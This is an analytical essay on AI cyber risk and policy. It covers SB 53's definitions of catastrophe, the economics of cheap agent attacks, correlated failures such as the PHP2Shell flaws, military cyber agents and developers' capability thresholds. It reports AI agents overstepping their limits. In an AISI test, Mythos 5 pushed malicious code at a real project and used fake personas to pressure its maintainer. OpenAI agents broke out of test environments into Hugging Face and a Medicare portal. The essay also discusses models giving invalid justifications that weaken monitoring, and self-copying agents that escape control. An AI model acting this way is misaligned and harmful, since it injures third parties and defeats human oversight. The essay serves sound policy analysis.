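AISI set agents the goal of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It ran the test 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent took action against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs.

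In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake people to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm, though it said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access, so the agent had not escaped from anything. SB 53's control clause therefore fits the case poorly, and its cyber clause fits better.

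AISI made the behaviour more likely by not telling the agents what they were forbidden to do online, although failing to forbid an attack is not the same as requesting one. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But AISI found unsanctioned actions even in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

Mythos 5 may also have treated the people it targeted as part of a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* by recreating the evaluation in a simulated setting. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.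 Whether the model believed its targets were real matters for judging how well its training worked, but it doesn't change how the attack is classified. An attack is classed as unrequested based on what people asked for. Investigators can usually look that up, but they may never be able to tell what a model took to be real.

Sometimes the people instructing an agent are wrong about whether its targets are real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. These attacks were also unrequested, since nobody wanted those victims harmed, but Claude was acting on false information from its testers. A correctly configured network would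 have prevented these four attacks, whereas better training might have stopped Mythos 5.

### Whether autonomy should matter

One view is that a definition of catastrophe should count the harm and ignore who made the decisions. If a patient dies because a cyberattack closed the nearest emergency department, the harm is the same whether a criminal approved the break-in or an agent chose it. SB 53's condition looks especially strange from the victims' perspective, because it can exclude a mass killing on the grounds that a person was closely watching the agent.

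One reply is that autonomous attacks can be faster and more numerous. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the expertise and availability of human operators limit the attacks that rely on them, while an autonomous system could work continuously on many targets at once. If one operator can follow three break-ins at a time, a gang of ten can run 30, but a gang that hands the work to autonomous agents can run as many as it can pay for. Defenders have less time to warn one another, and a flaw that once would have led to a few break-ins before the patch arrived could lead to hundreds.

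Autonomy helps to predict how much damage a model could do, which is a good reason to watch for it before an attack. It is a weaker reason to make autonomy a condition for classifying an attack afterwards, when investigators can count the victims. An attack directed by people may also be fast. If three skilled operators used a very good agent to shut down every hospital in a country overnight, the attack would be just as large as if the agent had done it unsupervised.

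The argument from deterrence applies mainly to unrequested attacks. A criminal may hold back for fear of prison, and a government for fear of retaliation. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that highly skilled groups may pay more attention to international norms. Delegating an attack doesn't remove this restraint, because a person still has to decide to launch it. In an unrequested attack nobody makes that decision, so the threat of punishment can work only in advance, on the companies that build and run the agent. Victims may also have trouble working out whom to blame. Hugging Face waited five days to find out. If an agent shut down part of a country's electricity grid during a military crisis, the country's government might blame a rival sooner than that.

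Responsibility is a better reason to separate the cases. Serious hacking offences generally require intent, and although prosecutors can look for the person who wanted a directed or delegated attack, there may be no such person when nobody requested it. The 2026 incidents therefore raised questions about liability and disclosure, as The Record noted in its coverage of the AISI test. Anthropic and the institute could each reasonably hold the other responsible, because Anthropic had trained the model but the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and connected it to the internet. Out-Law, a law firm's news service, drew attention to the lack of instructions about what the agents were not allowed to do.

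Legal duties on developers can fill some of this gap. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), explains that the bill requires a large developer's published framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These duties are relevant to the Medicare and Hugging Face attacks because both came from models that OpenAI was training or testing internally.

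But none of this justifies leaving directed attacks out of the definition. SB 53's weapons clause covers expert help even though the state can prosecute whoever releases the weapon, and the same reasoning would apply to cyberattacks. A more consistent approach would define a catastrophe by its harm and the AI's contribution, then use autonomy to decide who has to do what.

### Oversight that cannot keep pace

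Under SB 53, whether an attack counts as the agent's own often depends on the word "meaningful", which the law's definition of catastrophic risk does not explain. Suppose a company employs one person to watch 2,000 agents, each of which takes an action every ten seconds. That person would have to check 200 actions a second. The company could truthfully say that a human supervised its agents, but the supervision would make almost no difference to what the agents did.

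A more useful test compares two lengths of time. Oversight can prevent a harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop the agent < time until the harm is done.

In the Medicare case, the break-in happened between about four and five in the morning on 19 June. According to Information Age, OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days later, after a retrospective review covering billions of runs. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, was emailed about it on 10 September, and its staff first noticed the email the following afternoon. Any monitoring OpenAI had in June did not amount to meaningful oversight of that agent.

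The Hugging Face case is worse in one respect, because OpenAI had warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted the company on 27 June, about two weeks before the break-in, and that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The alert came in time, and the failure was in deciding how to respond to it.

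AISI shut down every run within an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July. AISI says that its general security monitoring detected the activity after the fact, and that monitoring designed for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked it sooner. During those three days, the most effective human intervention came from the project maintainer who rejected the code. That maintainer was a target of the attack and could not have shut the agent down, so the rejection should not count as oversight of the agent.

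On its ordinary meaning, "meaningful" oversight in SB 53 should be oversight that could realistically have changed the outcome. Otherwise the word adds nothing, and a company could keep its agents out of the clause by appointing a supervisor who couldn't realistically stop them. The danger of this reading is that, in hindsight, any oversight that failed to prevent a disaster can look meaningless, even if it was good and the company was unlucky. A regulator could reduce that problem by testing oversight beforehand, staging a harmless unauthorised action without warning the staff and timing how long they take to stop it.

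In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would halt any process that triggers a security alert if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring would need about 20% more computing power relative to the work it monitors. Thirty minutes is short compared with the five hours and 18 minutes that the fastest agent needed to break into AISI's Zero Energy network, but it is far too long if the agent is already inside a hospital's network and about to wipe the patient records. The 30 minutes also start only when something raises an alert.

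An agent's written reasoning may not provide that alert. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that monitoring becomes harder when models give invalid justifications for their actions. If the agent writes that its target is only a simulation, a reviewer may let it continue, and in a testing laboratory that will often be true.

Approving an agent at the start isn't enough. Verma and Tkeshelashvili note that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use. They recommend staged releases, live monitoring and repeated authorisation, so that permission to continue depends on what the agent has been doing.

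The same standard should apply to criminals. A gang member who reads each of the agent's proposals and rejects some is supervising it, but one who clicks "approve all" on 300 break-ins and then watches the results has delegated the attack, and SB 53's cyber clause should cover it.

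## How cheap attacks could add up to a catastrophe

As far as anyone knows, the agents in the 2026 incidents injured nobody. One argument for expecting much worse is that if an attempted break-in costs a few dollars, criminals can try it on almost everyone, and the resulting thefts and outages might together do as much damage as a disaster.

This argument needs evidence that cheap attacks would lead to far more crime, and also that this crime would add up to a catastrophe rather than just a higher yearly toll.

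### A skilled criminal who is short of staff

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) try to formalise the risk in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. In their threat model (a description of the attacker that defenders should plan for), the attacker is a criminal who understands the technology and can use the best agents available, either through a developer's service or on private machines. The criminal doesn't have a government's resources, a new way of breaking encryption or inside access to anyone's systems. The criminal wants to make as much money as possible in total from a large and varied population of victims, and is limited mainly by a shortage of skilled labour.

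The paper doesn't number its premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Skilled labour is scarce, so attackers have had to choose between working hard on a few valuable targets and using crude automated tools on thousands.
2. Agents make each attempt so cheap that an attacker can fail most of the time and still profit.
3. Software that was too obscure to repay an attacker's effort therefore becomes worth attacking.
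4. Agents can also tailor an attack to each victim, which used to cost too much to do on a large scale.
5. Break-ins can then spread through connected systems faster than people can respond.

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that widespread breaches become more likely. They argue that developers' safeguards won't prevent this, because criminals can run openly released models on their own machines and train them not to refuse.

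There is good evidence that agents save labour. *The WordPress Chain Massacre* (Ryan A., 2026) describes how the security firm Calif used OpenAI's coding agent to build a set of linked exploits for WordPress sites in less than an hour. The job would usually take a skilled operator a few weeks. If "a few weeks" means 120 working hours, the agent cut the time by a factor of more than 100. But experts directed the agent, so we can't infer from this how well a beginner would have done.

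The premise about neglected software depends on the difference between fixed and variable costs. Studying a program and building a reliable exploit for it takes about the same work whether 40 organisations use the program or four million do. If that work costs $200,000, it comes to $5,000 per target for a booking system used by 40 clinics, and five cents per target for a program used by four million websites. Attackers have therefore concentrated on popular software, and their lack of interest in the clinics has been the clinics' best protection. If an agent could do the same work for $400, the cost per clinic would fall to $10.

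Zhuo and colleagues expect attackers to enter a network through barely maintained components, such as small web services and the computers inside equipment, and then move into its more sensitive parts.

After breaking in, an agent can tailor its attack to the victim. Ransomware has mostly treated victims alike, locking their files and demanding money, because studying each one took too long. An agent can go through thousands of documents, as well as pictures and recordings, to work out what a particular victim would pay most to recover or keep private. It can also change its methods when it meets a defence, which makes it harder to catch with tools that look for signs of known attacks.

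The paper gives the least support to the premise about speed and spread, although the argument relies mainly on that premise to show that the risk is catastrophic. Zhuo and colleagues make the argument in a section headed "Catastrophic Cybersecurity Risks in the AI Agent Era", but they don't specify there how much harm counts as catastrophic. They could mean a billion dollars in losses, a national blackout or a year of heavy losses for small businesses. If the other four premises are true, cybercrime will grow, perhaps by a lot, but it doesn't follow that any one event will pass the thresholds in SB 53 or in OpenAI's policy.

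### When an attack pays

The paper explains the attacker's economics in words. A simple inequality captures the main idea. An attempt is worth making if

p × V > c

where p is the probability that it succeeds, V is the payoff from a success and c is the cost of trying. The following numbers are invented, except that $50 is about what the computing cost in the fastest break-in to AISI's Zero Energy test network.

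| | Human team | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $30,000 | $50 |
| Chance of success | 30% | 1% |
| Smallest payoff that covers the cost | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected profit from a victim who would pay $8,000 | A loss of $27,600 | $30 |

The agent in this example is thirty times less likely to succeed than the human team, but it can profitably attack victims one-twentieth the size. The team would lose money attacking a dental practice that would pay $8,000 to get its records back. An attacker who uses the agent against 100,000 such practices spends $5 million, collects $8 million from 1,000 successful break-ins, and makes a profit of $3 million.

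This is why Zhuo and colleagues are not troubled by agents' low test scores. The best results they list for early 2026 include 12.5% on CVE-bench, a test of exploiting known flaws, and 28.9% on CyberGym, a test of finding and triggering a flaw in a large project. Either rate would be more than enough for the attacker described above. These scores are now badly out of date. The paper's remark that agents "may not routinely discover new zero-day vulnerabilities" is also out of date, given that GPT-6 Astra found several during Irregular's tests.

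There is a serious gap in the inequality, however. It treats a successful break-in as money in hand. A criminal still has to persuade the victim to pay, move the payment past banks and investigators, and often share it with accomplices. If this costs k for each success, the condition becomes

p × (V − k) > c

At $4,000 per victim, the expected return on an attempt against the dental practice falls from $80 to $40. Each attempt costs $50, so the same campaign now loses $1 million. Agents could take over some of this work, especially the negotiating, but laundering money depends more on willing people and usable accounts, which cheaper computing doesn't provide.

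A gang can also handle only a limited number of victims. Five people who each deal with four victims a week can collect ransoms from about 1,000 a year. If their agent breaks into 20,000 organisations, they will presumably pursue the 1,000 that can pay most. That limits the gang's income but may not limit the harm. An agent that locks every victim's files as soon as it gets in would leave the other 19,000 with locked files and nobody to negotiate with.

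The attacker's income can also understate the harm, since a practice that pays the attacker $8,000 might lose $60,000 while it is closed. Even so, 1,000 such victims would lose $60 million in total, and it would take nearly 17,000 to reach $1 billion. Those losses would count as catastrophic under SB 53 only if a court also treated all 17,000 break-ins as a single incident.

Zhuo and colleagues discuss several doubts about their own position. One is that attackers may avoid agents because real networks are messy and criminals need stealthy, reliable tools. They reply that criminals adopted phishing kits even when the kits were unreliable, and that an agent which automates only part of an attack still changes its cost. Britain's NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn, which supports this reply. They also consider whether investment in AI might slow and progress stall.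 This was reasonable to raise in February 2026, but the Zero Energy results make it hard to count on such a slowdown.

They concede more on the difficulty of training an expert hacking agent. Good records of complicated attacks are scarce, agents have had little practice with specialist security tools, and new attacks may not resemble anything in the training data. They also concede that if developers overcome these problems, keeping the agents in responsible hands will become even harder. This is awkward for their main proposal, that defenders should train such agents, confine them to audited test networks and use the results to train other agents that can only defend. The proposal may still be right, but it requires a standard of containment that OpenAI failed to meet five months later, when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

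None of these doubts touches the step from many crimes to one catastrophe, which is where the argument is weakest.

### When losses arrive together

Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance each year of losing $1 million to a cyberattack. If the attacks are unrelated, about 100 firms will be hit in a typical year, for a total loss of about $100 million. The total will almost always fall between $70 million and $130 million. For it to reach $1 billion, 1,000 firms would have to be hit in the same year, and the chance of that is too small to matter.

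Now suppose all 10,000 firms run the same program, and each year there is a 1% chance that someone exploits a flaw in it and hits every one of them. In 99 years out of 100 there is no loss, and in the other the loss is $10 billion. The expected loss is still $100 million a year and each firm's own risk hasn't changed, but the chance of a loss above $1 billion in a given year has risen from practically zero to 1%.

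This is called correlated failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a weakness or depend on one another. The failure can be limited to a small share of the systems. If an attack on the shared program reached only 5% of the firms, the loss would be $500 million. Under these assumptions, the attack would have to reach more than 10% of the firms to pass SB 53's billion-dollar threshold, so anything that kept the share at 10% or less would prevent a catastrophe even if the attack still happened.

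The figure of $1 million per firm is plausible for a serious case. *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a study of 69,683 insurance claims. Half of the claims from large enterprises exceeded about $283,000, and the top 2.5% exceeded $22 million. Cyberwrite, which models such losses and sells its results to insurers, says that claims understate the full loss.

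Firms can share a weakness without knowing it if they run the same software or buy from the same supplier, as the twelve hospitals did in the version of the attack where one records company served them all. According to the ratings agency Moody's, the share of the organisations it rates that suffered an attack through a third party rose from 19% in 2020 to 39% in 2025 (cited in Hinton, 2026, *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm*).

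When many businesses depend on the same power, payments or cloud computing provider, an attacker has to break into only one organisation to disrupt them all. Imagine that an agent disables a payments company and 20,000 shops each lose $3,000 in sales a day. The losses pass $1 billion on the seventeenth day, even though the agent never touched the shops' computers. Patching those computers would not have helped. SB 53 probably wouldn't count most of this loss. Recovery can also take longer when many firms are hit at once. If 10,000 firms need the same few thousand specialists in the same week, most will have to wait, and an outage that would have cost a firm $1 million if it were the only one hit may cost it much more.

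The tailoring premise matters more here than Zhuo and colleagues make clear. In the past, an attacker who wanted to hit thousands of organisations in one night generally needed a flaw that they all shared. An attacker with enough capable agents could use a different flaw against each. The common cause would then be the attacker rather than a shared flaw, and running different software from other organisations would offer less protection.

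But the criminal in their model has little reason to attack everyone on one night. Doing so would create more victims than a gang could collect from and make the gang a priority for police worldwide. A gang would make more money by attacking a steady stream of victims, which is much closer to the first example than the second. An attacker out for profit could still cause a catastrophe by mistake, if an attack spread further than intended or brought down a supplier whose importance the attacker hadn't understood.

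### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A large natural test of correlated failure, in which many systems fail from the same cause, began on 21 October 2026. The maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs on the servers behind roughly 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker take control of a web server without logging in. *NSA warns of critical website flaw* (Sellers, 2026) describes the flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, as the case cyber insurers dread most, because one flaw could affect thousands of their customers at once.

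Defenders had found the flaws with the kind of AI tools that attackers could also use. An outside audit had already found one of them in 2024, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). The maintainers couldn't agree on a fix that wouldn't break other people's software, and they knew of no way to use the flaw to take over a server, so the work kept stalling. In 2026 PHP joined Patch the Planet, an OpenAI security programme, and Calif began an audit under it, according to *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026). Calif reported both flaws on 11 August. OpenAI and two other security companies also found them.

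The maintainers then needed 71 days to prepare and release the fixes, and the flaws did not stay secret that long. Rumours spread on social media, Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working, and the PHP Foundation accuses another security company, Chainguard, of publishing software that contained the fix before everyone else could install it. Attackers can compare a repaired program with the old version to learn what was wrong.

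*PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large number of websites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell in the ten hours before the announcement and tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it. The count reached hundreds of thousands within two hours and millions by the next day. This is good evidence that attempts can increase faster than people can respond, but a simple script can send a million requests, so it isn't evidence that autonomous agents were at work.

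On 22 October officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said that they had seen no attempts lead to a break-in. Four days later there was still no mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, though a researcher had recorded 35 successful intrusions on decoy servers set up in a way that favoured the attacker. One security firm withdrew an earlier statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency.

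Later reports were more serious. On 28 October, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and reached a network with links to the US government. A week later, Ferreira (2026) reported in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a new exploit combining several flaws was severely damaging servers. On 23 November, Arghire (2026) described in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* another flaw that reopened the route the October fixes had closed. The security industry hasn't settled how serious these events were, and in December Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether it had overreacted.

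Some of the cost came from precautionary shutdowns. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the announcement, and Japanese banks and airlines suspended services. *PHP2Shell shutdowns test cyber policy triggers* (Cueto, 2026) reports that the insurance broker Marsh Re attributed the early losses to these shutdowns rather than to breaches. A shared flaw can therefore disrupt thousands of organisations at once without anyone exploiting it, because they all switch off their own systems. A definition that counts only harm from attacks would exclude these losses, perhaps rightly, but an agent that only disclosed such a flaw publicly could still cause large losses.

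### Patching, variety and the insurers' forecast

Companies usually respond to a shared flaw by patching it, which is slow. The median company that Moody's rates takes 87 days to fix half of the flaws in its systems that attackers are known to exploit. Greig reports that the security company Cisco Talos estimated that about 50% of the systems that need the PHP fix will never get it, partly because the official fixes don't cover old versions of PHP. According to CyberCube, a firm that models cyber losses, many products also have PHP inside them, so their owners may not know it is there and couldn't repair it if they did (Howard, 2026, *PHP Security Flaws Highlight Potential Systemic Risk Aggregation for Cyber Insurers*).

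For the same reason, AI helps defenders less than it might. Agents can find flaws and draft repairs in hours, but somebody still has to test each repair, release it and persuade the owners of ten-year-old servers to restart them. The Linux project's thousand or so repairs in October protect people who update, but they can also show attackers which flaws remain on machines that haven't been updated. On balance, defenders probably still gain from finding flaws first, because otherwise attackers would find them and tell nobody. But the gain goes mainly to organisations with competent staff, not to the neglected targets that worried Zhuo and colleagues.

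In the first days, differences between systems protected more of them from PHP2Shell than patching did. The insurer Coalition explained why in a November forecast, which Hinton summarises. Crashing a vulnerable server is easy, but taking control of one requires weeks or months of work, because a standard protection keeps changing where code and data sit in the server's memory. PHP also comes in many versions, from many vendors and with many settings, so an exploit built for one combination fails on others. Coalition adds that a break-in becomes an insurance claim only when the ransom note arrives or the data leaks, usually weeks later.

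For similar reasons, CyberCube expects a long series of separate losses that will shrink as owners install the fixes, rather than a single catastrophe. AM Best, another ratings agency, thinks some attackers may wait before using the access they have gained. If so, the limit on how fast criminals can collect money is helping to spread out the losses.

This forecast assumes that adapting an exploit to each kind of server takes scarce human skill, but agents could make that assumption false. In the earlier example of 10,000 firms, if half never install the fix and an exploit works on only 6% of those 5,000, it hits 300 firms and costs $300 million. If agents can adapt the exploit to work on half of the 5,000, it hits 2,500 firms and costs $2.5 billion, even though the flaw and the rate of patching are the same.

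The assumption already shows signs of weakening. The training company OffSec, also cited by Hinton, says that researchers at the security firm Wiz used AI to finish in a week what once took a top team months. SC Media UK reports that the head of Trail of Bits, one of the firms that found the flaws, said its unreleased exploit worked on several standard set-ups. Wiz and Trail of Bits are expert defenders, with skills that many criminals lack. Coalition also sells insurance and security tools, so it has some interest in telling customers that the quiet won't last.

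Attacks that only crash a server deserve more attention than they get in these forecasts. A criminal who wants data or a lasting foothold needs control of the server, but someone who wants to stop the service may only need to crash it, which Coalition says "takes an afternoon". The variety of PHP systems gave less protection against this kind of attacker, and the October attackers may just have had little use for crashed websites.

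Insurers have no agreed estimate of how bad a correlated attack could be. They call the problem accumulation, meaning that one event produces claims on many policies. Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*, describes that reinsurer's study of the risks disclosed by 91 of America's largest companies. In the study, "extreme cyber accumulation" by definition exceeds what private insurers can cover, so the term classifies risks without estimating their size or likelihood. CyberCube has published a grid of six families of AI-related loss and eleven types of insurance policy, but Hinton (2026), in *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*, notes that all 66 squares are blank for each insurer to fill in.

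### Military agents

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, worry that a state could build an autonomous agent to attack an enemy and then lose control of it. This path to catastrophe doesn't depend on collecting ransoms. Following the legal scholar Richard Posner, they define catastrophes as "events of low or unknown probability that if they occur inflict enormous losses", and note that Posner placed the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami near the bottom of the scale. The tsunami killed more than 200,000 people, so their standard is thousands of times higher than SB 53's.

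Dubber and Lazar argue that a military agent would probably be designed to attack systems whose failure kills people, because threatening a rival's electricity, fuel and water is a powerful way to coerce it. A state might also want an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys its leadership or cuts it off from the internet. They think automatic retaliation would appeal most to smaller countries that can't afford nuclear weapons. And because each state fears that its rivals will deploy an agent first, it has a reason to deploy its own before testing it properly.

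They then argue that a runaway cyber agent would be much harder to stop than a runaway drone. A single rogue drone resembles an industrial accident, and it needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance to keep running. A cyber agent can copy itself, so one with copies in many countries, or with parts spread across many machines, could survive the loss of any one of them and replace what it had lost. Defenders could never be sure they had found every copy.

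Dubber and Lazar acknowledged in 2025 that there was no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this sort. They thought the main thing missing was an agent's ability to choose and carry out the final stage of an operation reliably without a person. That ability looks much closer now that OpenAI's models have broken into the simulated Zero Energy network unaided.

Dubber and Lazar answer the objection that autonomous agents are too brittle for war by arguing that computer networks are an easier environment than a battlefield, since network traffic follows written rules and comes with labels. The WannaCry and NotPetya worms together did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 without any ability to adapt. Critics may also say that defenders would notice the traffic if a large AI model copied itself, but Dubber and Lazar point to several breaches in which attackers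 moved hundreds of gigabytes before anyone raised the alarm. This reply is only partly convincing, because a model copied unnoticed still couldn't run as an agent without suitable hardware, and an agent spread over many ordinary machines would be slow. Dubber and Lazar admit the slowness but regard it as an engineering problem that a well-funded state could solve within a few years.

The motives they attribute to states can also weigh against building an agent that nobody can recall. A threat works as coercion only if the state that makes it can hold back when the other side gives in, so such an agent is poorly suited to coercion. Generals also have their own reasons to dislike weapons that might harm their own side. The automatic retaliator is the exception, because a state would build it to act when nobody is left to give orders. The case for worrying about loss of control is therefore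 much stronger for that design than for military cyber agents in general.

A copy of an agent that survives on the internet, perhaps in a neglected data centre, harms nobody until it reaches something like the controls of a water system. The variety that hindered the October attackers may hinder it too. But the agent could keep trying for years, and it would only need to stop the pumps. Patching would close some routes while the agent looked for others.

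They think an international ban would do little. Inspectors couldn't easily verify it, because a state that reveals its exploits makes them useless, and software leaks more easily than uranium. They have more confidence in precautions that utilities have long known about but often skipped to save money, such as separating the networks that run different services, keeping offline copies of records and making sure staff can work the equipment by hand. These precautions don't depend on finding the agent. For example, a water company would have a month to rebuild its computers if its staff could run the pumps by hand for that long.

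## Capability levels used in place of harm

Most AI developers define cyber risk by what a model can do, because they can test an agent's abilities but not all the conditions that determine how much harm it would cause. For example, if an agent broke into a water company's computers, whether anyone died would depend partly on whether the company's staff could run the pumps by hand.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI closely tracks a kind of risk only if it can test for abilities that closely correspond to the potential for harm. There must also be a plausible path to severe harm (thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) that people could not already cause with the tools of about 2021, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI studies dangers that fail these criteria but doesn't set capability levels for them. One is "long-range autonomy",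 the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without a person directing it. The framework therefore tracks cyber skill as a risk in its own right and covers autonomy mainly through the wording of the cyber levels.

### Four kinds of threshold

A threshold can be based on the computation used to train a model, what the model can do, the disasters it could contribute to, or the likelihood of a given amount of harm. Most developers base theirs on capability. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from disasters, which it calls catastrophic outcomes.

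| Threshold | Example | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | SB 53's 10²⁶ training operations | The size of the training run | Skill that comes from better data, methods or tools |
| Capability | OpenAI's "Critical" level | What a model achieves in tests | Who can use the model, what they want, and how well targets defend themselves |
| Outcome | Meta's list of catastrophic outcomes | Whether a model could contribute substantially to a listed disaster | Disasters that nobody listed, and how likely each one is |
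| Risk | A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of an attack that kills 50 people (invented) | Likelihood and severity together | Little in principle, but the estimates are very uncertain |

Training computation is the easiest measure to calculate, and a developer can work it out before training starts. But SB 53 treats a model trained on software the same as one trained with the same amount of computation to translate novels. The law uses computation to decide which models and developers its duties cover, and a crude measure may be good enough for that.

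Meta prefers to base its thresholds on outcomes because the disasters it must prevent change less than its models' abilities do. It lists the outcomes, imagines scenarios that could bring each one about, and works out which abilities a model would need in each scenario. Then it tests for those abilities, so an outcome threshold also ends in a capability test. The advantage of this approach is that the company has to decide what harm an ability could cause, but the list may be incomplete, and Meta acknowledges that it can't claim to have anticipated every scenario.

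### The companies' cyber levels

OpenAI's policy has two cyber levels, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out. It could do this by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities useful in a real operation. "Critical" is for a new kind of threat with "no ready precedent". A model reaches it if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

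OpenAI's policy requires safeguards for a model at High before release and before large-scale use inside the company. At Critical, it requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls strict enough for that level.

OpenAI's compliance document for California and the EU includes almost the same levels but calls them Tier 2 and Tier 3. Tier 2 also requires the model to give "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", whereas High doesn't specify who benefits.

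Other developers put more weight on how much a model helps an attacker. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets one cyber level, which a model reaches if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at "severe scale". Under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework of February 2025, a model crosses the threshold if it gives a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, material help in finding valuable new vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, from the same month, grades models from low to critical.

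Meta lists three cyber outcomes, each involving large-scale casualties or "significant financial loss". The first is a cheaper or easier attack on an organisation with security typical of its kind. The second is the automated exploitation of zero-days that human experts would need a month or more to find in popular software. The third is fraud, extortion and scams on a much larger scale, which may not involve breaking into any system.

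Four elements recur in these definitions, though no company uses them all in the same way.

| Level | Zero-days | Hardened targets | Automation | Help for less skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not required | "Reasonably hardened" | Whole attacks, or finding and exploiting flaws | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, Critical | Required on one of two routes | Required | Required | Not mentioned |
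| Meta, cyber outcomes | Required for one outcome | Typical security is enough for one outcome | Varies by outcome | Part of one outcome |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Any help that adds enough harm |
| Amazon, 2025 | New, valuable flaws | Not specified | Exploitation | Moderately skilled people |

The focus on hardened targets leaves out some attacks that could hurt many people. The imagined attack on twelve hospitals needs neither a zero-day nor a hardened target if the hospitals have left old flaws unrepaired, so a model well short of Critical could carry it out. OpenAI's High level would probably cover such a model, but at that level OpenAI requires no safeguards against misuse until the model is released.

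Much of the wording leaves the decision to the company. Meta doesn't specify how large a "significant" financial loss is, and "severe scale" could mean fifty deaths or fifty thousand. Even with an exact figure for harm, the company would have to decide how much a model contributes to it.

The answer also depends on what the company compares the model with. Suppose a company counts only a halving of the cost of an attack as significant, and five models come out in succession, each cutting that cost by 40%. If the company compares each model with the one before, none crosses the threshold, even though the fifth brings the cost down to about 8% of its original level. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example of a baseline for deciding whether a danger is new, and Meta compares costs with what attackers could do without frontier AI. But a fixed baseline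 can exaggerate what a particular release adds, because an attacker refused access to the fifth model could still use the fourth.

### How OpenAI classified Astra

In early August 2026, internal tests showed a large improvement in the coding and hacking skills of Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

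OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place.

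OpenAI's April 2025 policy called for a complete halt if a model had reached Critical and OpenAI had not yet specified suitable safeguards. By 18 August, some of Astra's training and testing met the new requirements, while a significant amount of other work remained paused. OpenAI could argue that it had specified the safeguards and was applying them. A critic could reply that OpenAI was still working out what the Critical standard should be while parts of the project continued. The policy doesn't settle which is right, because it left that standard to be defined later.

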